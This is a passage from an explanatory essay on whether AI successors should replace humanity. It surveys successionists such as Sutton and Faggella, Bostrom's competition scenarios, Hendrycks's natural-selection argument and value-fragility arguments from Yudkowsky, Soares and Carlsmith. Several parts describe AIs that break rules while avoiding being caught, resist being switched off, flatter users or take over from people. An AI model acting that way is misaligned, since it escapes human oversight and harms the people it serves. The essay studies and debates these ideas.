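A more modest proposal is to create artificial successors only if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to preserve them. But they imagine a slow, inescapable disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, in which we might build humanoid robots to carry on what was best in humanity. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot imitate her dying daughter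 so perfectly that it can take her place.

In the table's terms, the alternative to these successors is an Earth with no people, so they need only be better than that. Lavazza and Vilaça think that even robots without consciousness might meet this standard. They could behave morally and preserve human knowledge, and they might one day restart life from chemicals and help it evolve towards conscious beings like us.

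Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replies that effort spent on AI successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. He accepts that a backup plan is sensible because prevention may fail, but doubts that unconscious successors would preserve much of value. He asks how many of us would want extra decades of life if we had to live them without consciousness, like sleepwalkers, even if we could still play the piano superbly. It seems to him that a world of unconscious systems making ever greater scientific advances would also have little value if nobody were there to notice them.

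Erler says humanity's extinction might be "benign" if we could survive as conscious successors, because the individuals would outlive the species. His objection to unconscious robots is strong against the idea that they would be valuable in themselves. It is weaker against using them to restart life, because they could be worth building for that purpose without being conscious, as a seed bank is.

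Lavazza and Vilaça, in their response to Erler, still think the robots are worth creating, but they reject the idea that we should hasten our own extinction because we are imperfect. Nina Panickssery makes the same distinction in *Why I am not a successionist*. She would build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable, but would not choose one over humanity just because it was better.

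Lavazza and Vilaça say that good design might not last, because robots in a hostile environment might compete for scarce energy and become aggressive or predatory. In reply to another critic, Walter Glannon, they say that successors might begin without some of our selfish tendencies, but that nothing guarantees they would build an ideal society. This is a problem for Shiller too. He describes traits that designers could give artificial minds, but his perpetual utopia also requires those traits to survive whatever happens after the designers are gone.

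### Good successors and moral patients

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks which AIs with goals different from ours we could reasonably hand the universe to. He separates this from the question of whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose suffering matters for its own sake. An AI could feel pain, and so deserve our concern, while wanting to fill the universe with something worthless. He thinks that whether an AI's goals are worth achieving matters more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient.

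Christiano thinks it is as accurate to compare AIs with corporations as with children. Many people assume that whatever our AI descendants choose will be fine, and he suspects this is because they picture AIs as children. If we can imagine AIs spreading through space as artificial children who make strange new art, we can equally imagine them as an automated PepsiCo that maximises something like profit. He doesn't claim that either comparison is close to the truth, and he allows that some unaligned AIs might make good successors. But the corporate comparison seems at least as natural for AIs that have won their place through commercial competition.

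### The present movement

Richard Sutton is the best-known scientist who advocates succession. In 2025, the year he won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is inevitable. He argued that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that control will pass to AIs or to augmented humans.

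This is a prediction about who will win, much like Larry Page's at Musk's party. Even if Sutton is right that resisting succession will fail, that doesn't show we should be glad about it. He gives a separate reason for optimism. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), adding that our understanding and consciousness could continue without "meat humans".

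Sutton also compares AIs to children, asking whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He is quoted in a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. But people who object to being killed are rarely concerned about their DNA. Shiller also thinks it doesn't matter what our successors are made of, but he insists that nobody should force replacement on anyone. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, told Jacobin that people like Sutton and Page were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime.

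Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, is more particular about which AIs should take over. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He looks in particular for consciousness and for *autopoiesis*, by which he means the ability to keep developing and to produce new kinds of experience and value. A conscious AI without autopoiesis might sit in unchanging bliss forever, while an autopoietic AI without consciousness might transform a galaxy with no one there to enjoy it. Shapiro (2026), who once held such views and now rejects them, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

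Guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, differ over what a worthy successor would be. The astronomer Martin Rees says that we should step aside if the new minds are conscious, and that losing our species would be less tragic than missing the chance to create a more diverse future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a wiser civilisation as the successor, with AI as a set of tools to help people think better, so humanity would hardly need to hand over to anyone.

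Faggella also holds invitation-only symposiums. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity was a torch carrying this flame, and that AI might carry it much further. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

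Over drinks, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI, although only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs trained on human text. The researcher's argument is a weaker form of Hanson's inheritance argument. It gives no reason to think the AIs' lives would be good, and a library that outlived us would preserve our text just as well.

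Samuel's evidence shows that some influential people hold these views, but not how many. Not everyone who expects a handover wants one. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a developer at a large AI lab says that permanent rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and that it would be much better than everyone dying. Like Lavazza and Vilaça, he is comparing AI rule with a catastrophe, so his remark is not evidence that AI rule would be better than human self-government.

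### Maximising the wrong thing

Some enthusiasts measure progress by intelligence. Vox reports that Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the pro-acceleration movement e/acc, describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. Critics answer that choosing a successor by maximising a quantity such as intelligence will probably produce something worthless. The paperclip maximiser, for example, would score very well on intelligence because it would be brilliant at reaching its goal.

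Complexity is no better. One standard definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A million repetitions of "ab" has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. *Hamlet* has more, but a random string of the same length has more still, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Anyone who maximised complexity in this sense would replace *Hamlet* with random symbols. Entropy, a measure of physical disorder, leads to a similar result, since a uniform cloud of gas has more of it than a living forest.

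A successionist can agree with all this and give up the formula. We can recognise that one person is kinder and wiser than another without a number to maximise, and we might come to recognise the same of an artificial mind after living alongside it for decades. Faggella insists that our successors be conscious, which already rules out the unconscious paperclip maximiser. Shiller's argument is about how well lives go, and intelligence is only one ingredient of that.

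This is a good reply, but it makes the case for a handover less urgent. Without a formula, people have to judge minds they may not understand, and a mistake might be irreversible. If we aren't sure what makes a life valuable, we have reason to move slowly and keep the option of stopping. That is hard to reconcile with e/acc's wish to develop advanced AI as fast as possible.

### When the winners live badly

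People who judge successors by their worth have no reason to accept whoever wins the competition. If competition fills a million planets with beings at welfare minus 1, then on the total view this is the worst future in the table, and every further planet makes it worse. Shiller's principle that we should improve future lives doesn't support accepting such a future either.

Lives barely worth living are a harder case. At welfare 1, the settlers' total is still 200,000 times that of ten billion humans at 5, so on the total view even a Malthusian universe would be better than humanity staying at home. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people reject the total view because of it. But even people who accept the total view should regret such a universe if flourishing settlers were possible, because the same planets could have held nine times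 as much welfare.

Shiller wants to replace us because evolution selected our ancestors for survival rather than well-being, and left us with pain, cruelty and desires we can't satisfy. Competition among artificial minds would also select for survival. If that selection were strong enough, it could give the winners the same kinds of defects.

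## The case that unchecked competition could eliminate what we value

Selection could have a worse result than winners who still feel pain and act cruelly. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes worlds in which competition slowly removes everything we care about while technology and intelligence keep improving. Hanson hopes that competition will produce something complex and interesting. Bostrom's worlds are complex, but in some of them no one is left who could find that complexity interesting.

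### The Panglossian view

Bostrom rejects the belief that evolution tends towards what is worthwhile, which he calls Panglossian after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who teaches that all is for the best. People who hold this belief can point to an impressive record. Evolution turned unconscious, self-copying chemistry into animals that think and talk. In the last few centuries, technology and culture, which develop in a partly similar way, have brought longer lives and much more wealth. Bostrom accepts that this is progress, but he denies that it gives us good grounds for expecting more.

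The rise of intelligence on Earth may have been partly luck. If life died out before evolving intelligence on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to wonder about their origins would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. Our past would look much the same whether the odds had been good or terrible. Even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, the trend may not continue, because minds like ours spread by helping our ancestors to reproduce and may not always have that effect.

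Bostrom says we should be agnostic about whether future competition will reward the wrong things, because we have no strong reason to think either that it will or that it won't. A critic can't refute this by showing that things might go well. But we can't tell from it how worried to be, because he puts no probability on either of his two scenarios.

### Outsourcing the mind

In the first scenario, some people become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience then improves until engineers can divide an emulated mind into modules, such as one for language and one for arithmetic, and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the other modules and earn more, so they spread.

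An emulation that needs its accounts done can rent an excellent arithmetic module instead of keeping its own. Later it rents a language module, and finally an executive module that examines its goals and makes its decisions. Each step makes it more efficient. Some emulations prefer to do everything themselves, but they gradually lose out to those that rent modules.

Eventually there may be no humanlike minds, only separate modules and vast networks of them. Bostrom points out that we don't usually think a corporation has feelings beyond those of its staff, or that a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain has harmed that part. If the future contains only such modules and networks, it could surpass us in science and industry without containing anyone whose welfare matters, which Bostrom calls an uninhabited society.

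This scenario might not happen if the most efficient systems resemble human minds. For example, a mathematics module might work well only with a language module shaped to fit it, which would make standard parts useless. Bostrom allows for this but sees no compelling reason to expect it, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The networks might also be conscious. We have no settled theory of which physical systems have experiences, and someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent and integrated system has them would expect these networks to have rich inner lives. But it would be reckless to rely on that theory, because if it is wrong, the universe could be left with no conscious beings.

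### All work and no fun

In the second scenario, everyone may still be conscious, but life is drudgery. Bostrom says much of life's meaning arguably comes from things we enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. A taste for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But in an economy of copied minds, the fittest worker might be one who does dull, repetitive work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Employers would copy that worker rather than an equally skilled colleague who stops every evening to play the piano.

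Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their hobbies *eudaemonic agents*, from the Greek word for flourishing. They spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, while their rivals spend all of theirs on growth.

### Why play and art have lasted

Our ancestors also faced competition, yet they danced and told jokes. Bostrom explains this partly by the usefulness of signals that are hard to fake. A peacock must be healthy to survive with an enormous tail, so peahens do well to prefer such tails. Similarly, a good joke shows a quick mind, and a lavish party shows wealth. Dancing and joking may have survived as such signals, and advanced beings might keep them for the same reason.

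Bostrom doubts that we can rely on costly displays to preserve what we value. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and emulations would copy themselves without mates. There may also be less wasteful ways to prove one's qualities. Banks already judge a borrower's wealth by her financial statements rather than her watch, and a future employer might pay an auditor to inspect a mind directly. Even if costly displays survive, they may not include ones we value, such as music. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, for example, competing chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

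Play and curiosity probably serve purposes besides display. Young animals seem to learn skills by playing, and curiosity helps people make discoveries. Better auditing wouldn't remove traits that are useful in themselves. Still, competition would preserve only as much play as gives an advantage, and most people want more than that.

We also live at an unusual time. Bostrom says human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium" because our inherited desires don't fit modern conditions. For example, couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. The world economy has long grown faster than the population, so average incomes have risen and Malthus has seemed wrong for two hundred years. But emulations could copy themselves faster than any economy could grow, bringing back the Malthusian condition. A government that guaranteed them all a minimum income and let them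 copy themselves freely would quickly go bankrupt.

*Technology will destroy human nature* compares the effect of unchecked competition to a 1967 experiment. Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials for making copies, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to build a protein coat, so strands that dropped the unnecessary parts copied themselves faster and took over. After 74 generations, the original 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. Fish in dark caves lose their eyes for a similar reason. These examples show how quickly selection can remove a trait that has stopped being useful. But competition doesn't always make organisms simpler. In richer environments, it gave the virus its long genome and the fish their eyes.

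### The arithmetic of slow replacement

The rivals could outgrow eudaemonic agents with only a small advantage and without attacking anyone. Suppose eudaemonic agents make up 99 per cent of the population. They spend some of their income on music and friends, so their numbers grow by only 2 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent reinvest everything and grow by 3 per cent. The number of eudaemonic agents per rival then falls from 99 to 99 × (1.02/1.03)^*t* after *t* years.

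After 100 years this ratio is about 37 to 1, so eudaemonic agents are still 97 per cent of the population, and few people would think they were in danger. But the two groups are equal in size after about 470 years, and after 1,000 years the eudaemonic share is 0.6 per cent. The table shows their numbers, first without any limit on growth and then with room for only 10 billion agents in total.

| Years | Eudaemonic share | Number without a limit | Number with a limit |
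|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 9.9 billion | 9.9 billion |
| 100 | 97% | 72 billion | 9.7 billion |
| 500 | 43% | 200 trillion | 4.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 3.9 billion billion | 57 million |
| 2,000 | 0.00003% | 1.6 billion billion billion | 3,300 |

If the total population can grow without limit, the number of eudaemonic agents rises every year even as their share falls. But under a population limit, each additional rival takes another agent's place, and the last eudaemonic agent disappears after about 2,800 years if the rivals keep the same relative advantage.

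Some limit seems unavoidable. Bostrom points out that even if we colonised space in all directions at the speed of light, we would gain resources at a rate that grew only with the square of time. Over the second thousand years, that rate would quadruple, while a population growing at 2 per cent a year would become 400 million times as large.

Secure property rights might save the eudaemonic agents from extinction by letting them keep what they already own. Bostrom doubts they could keep it forever, since much more powerful neighbours might rob them or get the laws changed. He adds that even if nobody robbed them, a falling share of resources would be a disaster, because rivals would take space and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have used for something more meaningful.

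This second complaint isn't always justified. Bostrom himself says that unconscious robots that owned property could in theory be good for eudaemonic agents if they increased total resources enough. A smaller share of a much larger total may be worth more. A falling share is therefore bad only if it leaves eudaemonic agents with fewer resources than they would otherwise have had.

The example also assumes that the difference in growth rates never disappears. If music and friendship made people better workers, the eudaemonic agents might catch up. But people who expect to be overtaken may give up their music long before it happens, so the loss could come much sooner than in the table.

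### The mood of a copied worker

Hanson expects his ems to work hard and be content. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether emulation workers would enjoy their lives. He warns against answering this by imagining how we would feel in their place. Their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, and in an unregulated market would choose whatever mood made them most productive. Whether the workers enjoyed their lives would therefore depend on which mood that was.

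Bostrom argues that modified emulations could be less happy than people are today. Surveys around the world find that people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, but a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not suit emulations. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it showed others that a person was healthy and well liked. If so, we are happier than efficient work requires, and an employer might do better with workers who worry constantly about making mistakes. Bostrom imagines running up a steep treadmill, with the next break more than 49 years away and death due at the moment it arrives.

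He also imagines the opposite. If people work best when they are joyful and eager, the emulations' lives could be close to paradise, especially as virtual palaces would be cheap. He doesn't say which outcome is more likely. In either case, the workers' happiness would be a by-product of someone else's pursuit of profit. Employers today have some reason to care about it because unhappy staff can leave, but an owner who can edit a worker's mind could remove the wish to leave.

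Bostrom also thinks that pleasure and pain might disappear, because an artificial mind may work better with some other system of motivation. Later, the workers might not be conscious at all. *Superintelligence* describes such a society, full of technological marvels but with nobody to enjoy them, as "a Disneyland with no children" (quoted in Scott Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, 2014).

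### Alexander's Moloch

Alexander is more confident than Bostrom that unchecked competition would go badly. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, he says he is pretty sure that Malthusian competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another would remove everything that isn't maximally productive, including love, family and art. He has told Hanson that he thinks it is crazy not to mind this outcome. His one hope, which he admits is crackpottery, is that such an economy might become so intricate that new living things evolve from its patterns, as we evolved from chemistry.

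Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" explains how competition can lead to results that no competitor wants. He takes the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for what is wrong with modern civilisation. Alexander imagines a few rats arriving on an island full of food, where they have time to make art. They breed until food is scarce. Then some rats abandon art and spend that time looking for food, so fewer of them die. After some generations, no rat makes art, and any group that revives it dies out. The rats are no better fed than before, because they have all given up art.

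Alexander thinks human life has escaped this fate partly because we have sometimes had more resources than we needed, and partly because bodies have limits. Even a slave owner who cares only about profit must let his slaves sleep. Companies also have to please customers and attract workers, and people can agree on laws and customs that restrain everyone at once. But he fears that technology will weaken these protections. For example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to offer wages that people will accept, but it would no longer need to if robots could pick coffee more cheaply.

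*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish agents, and that niceness can triumph if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose agents who give away 5 per cent of their gains grow by 2.85 per cent a year, while completely selfish agents grow by 3 per cent. If the generous agents start as 99 per cent of the population, they are still about 96 per cent after 1,000 years, but only about one in 20,000 after 10,000 years. A little generosity can therefore last a long time, perhaps long enough for people to find a way to protect it, but it won't last forever unless it benefits the generous agents enough to offset what they give away.

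Alexander and Hanson returned to the dispute after *The Age of Em* appeared. In *Book Review* (2016), Alexander said he really liked the book. Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, traces their disagreement about value to Alexander's preference for the ways of our forager ancestors. Hanson says Alexander doesn't think our larger numbers, greater comfort and longer lives make up for what we have lost through civilisation. This may fairly describe how they differ over ems, who are conscious, but it doesn't help with the uninhabited society, because extra comfort can't compensate beings who feel nothing.

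### Selection among AIs

Bostrom and Alexander mostly discuss emulations. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a similar argument about AIs developed by companies and armies. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs meet the first condition because people adapt them to different tasks, the second because developers reuse code, data and methods, and the third because developers copy successful designs and abandon unsuccessful ones.

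Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it would gain from it. If getting caught is rare enough, the second company will do better and others will copy it. AIs that are hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. An AI generation might take minutes, so such traits could spread much faster than they would in animals.

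Hendrycks doubts that the processes that made humans kind to one another would make AIs kind to us. People return favours because they expect more favours later, but AIs much more capable than us would have little to gain from us, just as we have little to gain from ravens. Animals help their relatives because they share genes, but we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that kinship has done little to protect cows from us.

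His definition of selfishness makes his conclusion sound more sinister than it is. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, also counts as selfish AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. By this standard, a washing machine that replaces a laundry worker would count as selfish. So even if selection favours selfish AIs, it need not favour hostile ones. Harmless-looking machines could still take over our work and our decisions one by one.

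Another difficulty is that people still choose which AIs to copy. Wolves became dogs partly because people kept the friendlier ones, and customers might do the same with AIs. Hendrycks replies that users reward AIs for seeming helpful, which includes telling them what they want to hear. He also expects competition to make companies reduce human oversight until AIs are designing the next AIs. His argument is therefore stronger if people have already lost most of their control than if they still choose carefully.

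Hendrycks also answers successionists who welcome this process. Arms races between animals have produced claws, armour and poisons, often without leaving either side better off. AIs could end up in a similar endless conflict, and if they can suffer, it would be as bad for them as for us. Even someone who wants AIs to settle the universe should therefore be willing to slow down. Hendrycks estimates that delay would lose at most a few galaxies a year, which is tiny compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

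### Biological descendants

The basic objection is to the process of competition, whoever takes part in it, although Hendrycks sets AIs against humans. Bostrom says it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. The uninhabited society would be worthless because its machines aren't conscious. He could welcome a civilisation of robots who fall in love and play jazz, and would regret one of humans who had lost all interest in either.

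Our biological descendants could become like that too. If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom thinks humans would probably evolve a direct desire for as many descendants as possible, or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might change even faster. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman. If 1 per cent of people had families that large, everyone else had two children, and all the children followed their parents' example, the large families would make up four-fifths of the population after four generations. Some children would leave, and large families can be very happy. But the example shows that selection can change what a population cares about even without machines.

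People who fear competing AIs because competition may destroy what they value also have some reason to worry about slow natural evolution. It gives us more time, but it doesn't guarantee that our descendants will keep our sense of humour, or even regret losing it. Hanson expects much the same, so he and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether to interfere.

Winning also doesn't show that the winners deserve the universe. Bostrom says that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make their victory good.

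Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a power with no outside competitors, that would use taxes, subsidies and bans to ensure that eudaemonic agents could thrive. He argues that only a singleton could keep this up, because a country or colony that tried it alone would fall behind its rivals. He admits, though, that a singleton might become a permanent tyranny.

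## The case for accepting posthumans only if they keep what matters

Many people agree with Bostrom that it doesn't matter what posthumans are made of, or how odd they would look to us, so long as they still care about the things that make life worth living. Hanson is fairly relaxed about what AIs will value, because he expects them to inherit our culture. People who share Bostrom's view are not relaxed about it, because they think a civilisation could thrive for a billion years after losing everything worth having. They disagree among themselves about how much of our values would have to survive, and the strictest think nearly all of them would.

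### Why value might be fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals". By metamorals he seems to mean the standards we use to revise our morals, as people did when they turned against slavery.

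Yudkowsky starts from the many different things we care about and imagines minds that lack just one of them. A mind with all our values except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A mind that wanted our feelings but didn't care what caused them might always feel that it had just helped a friend or made a discovery, without doing either. A mind that valued everything we do except experience might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, although he admits he isn't sure this is possible.

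Each of these minds shares nearly all our values, yet Yudkowsky thinks each would produce a worthless future. This makes sense if some parts of value multiply rather than add. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of consciousness, enjoyment, variety, contact with reality and freedom. A future with no variety and full marks for the rest gets 4 out of 5 if we add the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky says there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the future, but he doesn't say this of every value.

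He also argues that a mind that didn't get these values from us probably wouldn't get them at all. One objection is that some of them are useful, as boredom presumably was to our ancestors, so a mind without them might lose to rivals that had them. Yudkowsky replies that exploration is what's useful, and a mind can explore without getting bored. Someone who moves to a new town for a year might try a dozen restaurants in the first month. If she cared only about the food, she would then eat at the best one every night. Most people would go back to the others now and then, even though the food is worse, because they want novelty for its own sake.

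The reply is less convincing in a competitive world, where the best options keep changing. If rivals never stop inventing things, exploring may always be useful, and competing minds might lead varied lives whether or not they wanted to. But Yudkowsky could still say that they wouldn't enjoy the variety.

### What the paperclips are for

The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of a mind with none of our values, not a prediction that a company will build one. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* cites Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips make a good example partly because they stir no emotions, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the AI's goal were to win wars, readers might blame its violence on that goal, whereas with paperclips they can blame only the difference between its goal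 and ours. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, which replaces the paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, adds that the AI's designers could be competent and mean no harm.

The paperclip maximiser shows that a mind could be brilliant without sharing any of our goals, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. To show that such minds are likely, or that better ones are hard to make, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that our values are complex. In GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value*, he says that an AI that had to do the right thing without looking at humans any further would need a lot of information about what its goals should be. If pleasure were the only good, its makers might need to specify very little, and a paperclip maximiser would be an avoidable mistake.

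The condition about not looking at humans matters a great deal because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They therefore have plenty of information about what we value, though they may still not share our values.

### Caring about strange minds

Some people find this view parochial. They can imagine a galaxy of beings who are nothing like us but find great value in their own goals, and they think only a bigot would object. Yudkowsky says he would be delighted with beings "pursuing pleasures and experiences I can't begin to empathize with", but he thinks such a galaxy would exist only if someone wanted it to.

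Nate Soares, also of MIRI, develops this reply in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and doesn't care whether AIs agree. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get whatever satisfies them. This second wish would benefit others, but it is still a human wish, and he sees no reason to expect every intelligent being to share it.

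In Soares's parable, humans travelling among the stars meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones say they would love to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too strong, so they offer to trade. The puzzled humans ask whether conscious beings like the queen don't naturally care about one another. "No," the drones reply, "that's a you thing." Soares thinks we can wish the queen well even if she doesn't wish us well in return. So even if we knew our successors would be conscious, we wouldn't know whether they would leave room for anyone else.

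This is a good answer to the charge of parochialism, but it doesn't show that AIs will be like the ant queen, and Soares says he is stating his position rather than arguing for it. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* disputes that helping others in a way they like takes a very rare and precise form of caring, arguing that most people who learned that some creatures hated their help would try helping in another way. That seems right about most people today, but it applies to AIs only if they acquire the same habit from us. Human ancestry doesn't guarantee the habit either, since some Romans watched gladiators die for fun.

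### What Alexander would ask of a successor

Alexander gives a more specific list in his Astral Codex Ten essay. He expects the future to fall somewhere between his hopeful story about artistic robots and his pessimistic one about paperclips, and thinks it could be catastrophic or "basically fine" depending on which features it shares with each.

He puts consciousness first because its disappearance from the universe would be a loss, and perhaps a total one. Like Bostrom, he thinks that minds clever enough to outcompete us might not be conscious. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which current AIs lack. This is weak evidence that current AIs aren't conscious, since consciousness might involve brain waves only in brains.

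He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a model like GPT already run at once, but he isn't sure whether a group of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He says little about why individuality matters, though one possible reason is that friendship and argument need more than one person. Still, a single vast mind with a rich inner life might be very valuable, so individuality seems desirable but not essential.

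Individuality may also affect the other things on Alexander's list: art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would come with almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better paperclips. But if people make art mostly to impress one another, a hive mind with nobody to impress might make none. Alexander thinks music may be an accidental by-product of how the human brain works. He fears that ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove all of these.

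Some people want to avoid the problem by merging with AI and bringing their values along. Alexander doubts this would work, and not only because of the evidence from chess. He points out that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but that doing so would be a terrible idea. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring so much of your brain that it might no longer be yours.

Alexander's test is easier to pass than Yudkowsky's. In terms of the earlier scores, he treats consciousness as something we might multiply by, but he could treat music as something we add. A universe of happy philosophers without music would then be a little sad, but well worth having. Even so, he thinks successors he would be comfortable with won't appear by default. Someone who would still object to successors with every feature on his list must have another reason, such as loyalty to humans as such.

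### When a small difference becomes a disaster

Successors that inherit our values will probably do so imperfectly. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates several claims that determine whether that would be a disaster.

One claim is that two agents who start with slightly different feelings and convictions will still disagree to some extent after thinking everything through. Another is that if two agents' final values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimises as hard as possible will be nearly worthless to the other. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, two sisters might never agree about religion and still find each other's ideal worlds quite pleasant.

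The claim about optimisation rests on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Exam results are a fair guide to learning until a school only drills for exams. Similarly, two sets of values may lead to much the same everyday choices, but the best option in the whole universe judged by one set may be no better than a random option judged by the other.

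Suppose a successor has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and variety. We judge the result by multiplying the two amounts, so our ideal is 50 of each, which scores 2,500. The successor also values both, but it adds the amounts and counts a unit of variety as nine-tenths of a unit of pleasure. It therefore does best by spending all 100 units on pleasure, which scores 0 by our standard.

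Now suppose the successor gets less out of each extra unit of the same thing, as people usually do. If its satisfaction from each good grows with the square root of the amount, it maximises √*p* + 0.9√*v*, where *p* is pleasure and *v* is variety. It then spends about 55 units on pleasure and 45 on variety, which scores about 2,470 by our standard, or 99 per cent of the ideal. Both successors undervalue variety by a tenth, but only the one that values every extra unit of pleasure equally ruins the future.

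Carlsmith similarly points out that the paperclip maximiser example assumes an AI that wants one kind of thing, always wants more of it, and cares equally about all future times. An AI might instead have many goals and soon satisfy most of them. He also considers an AI that has slightly wrong ideas of what it means to be helpful, harmless and honest, as its makers want it to be. It isn't clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its goals before it acted very differently from one with the right ideas.

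The table shows which of the claims depend on extreme optimisation by one agent.

| Claim | Does it depend on one agent optimising to the extreme? |
|---|---|
| Agents who start with slightly different values will still differ after careful thought | No |
| An agent with completely alien goals will make a future worthless to us | No. Even a lazy paperclip maximiser makes little that we want |
| An agent whose final values differ slightly from ours will make a future nearly worthless to us | Largely. With milder efforts, similar values tend to recommend similar actions |
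| If many agents share power and none has exactly our values, the future will be nearly worthless to us | Not on one agent, but the many must either act as one or each optimise their own share to the extreme |

### Many agents instead of one

The last claim in the table matters most for a competitive future. Carlsmith says many people feel that fragility is less of a worry when no single agent is in charge, but he hasn't found a strong argument for this. Advanced agents might bargain until they behaved like one agent with a merged set of goals. They might also divide the universe among themselves, but if one filled its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the result would hardly be better than a universe of only paperclips.

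Rivals could, however, stop one another from going to extremes. In the earlier example, suppose the pleasure-loving successor has neighbours who force it to spend at least 30 units on variety. The result is 70 times 30, or 2,100, which is 84 per cent of our ideal instead of nothing. But this works only if the neighbours, however many there are, want variety and are strong enough to insist on it.

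Carlsmith also suggests that fragility matters less if agents are "nice", meaning they give some weight to how things go by other agents' standards. A nice successor could completely misunderstand music and still leave room for musicians. The generous wish that Soares describes is therefore especially important to pass on, because a successor that had it could be wrong about many other things without ruining the future.

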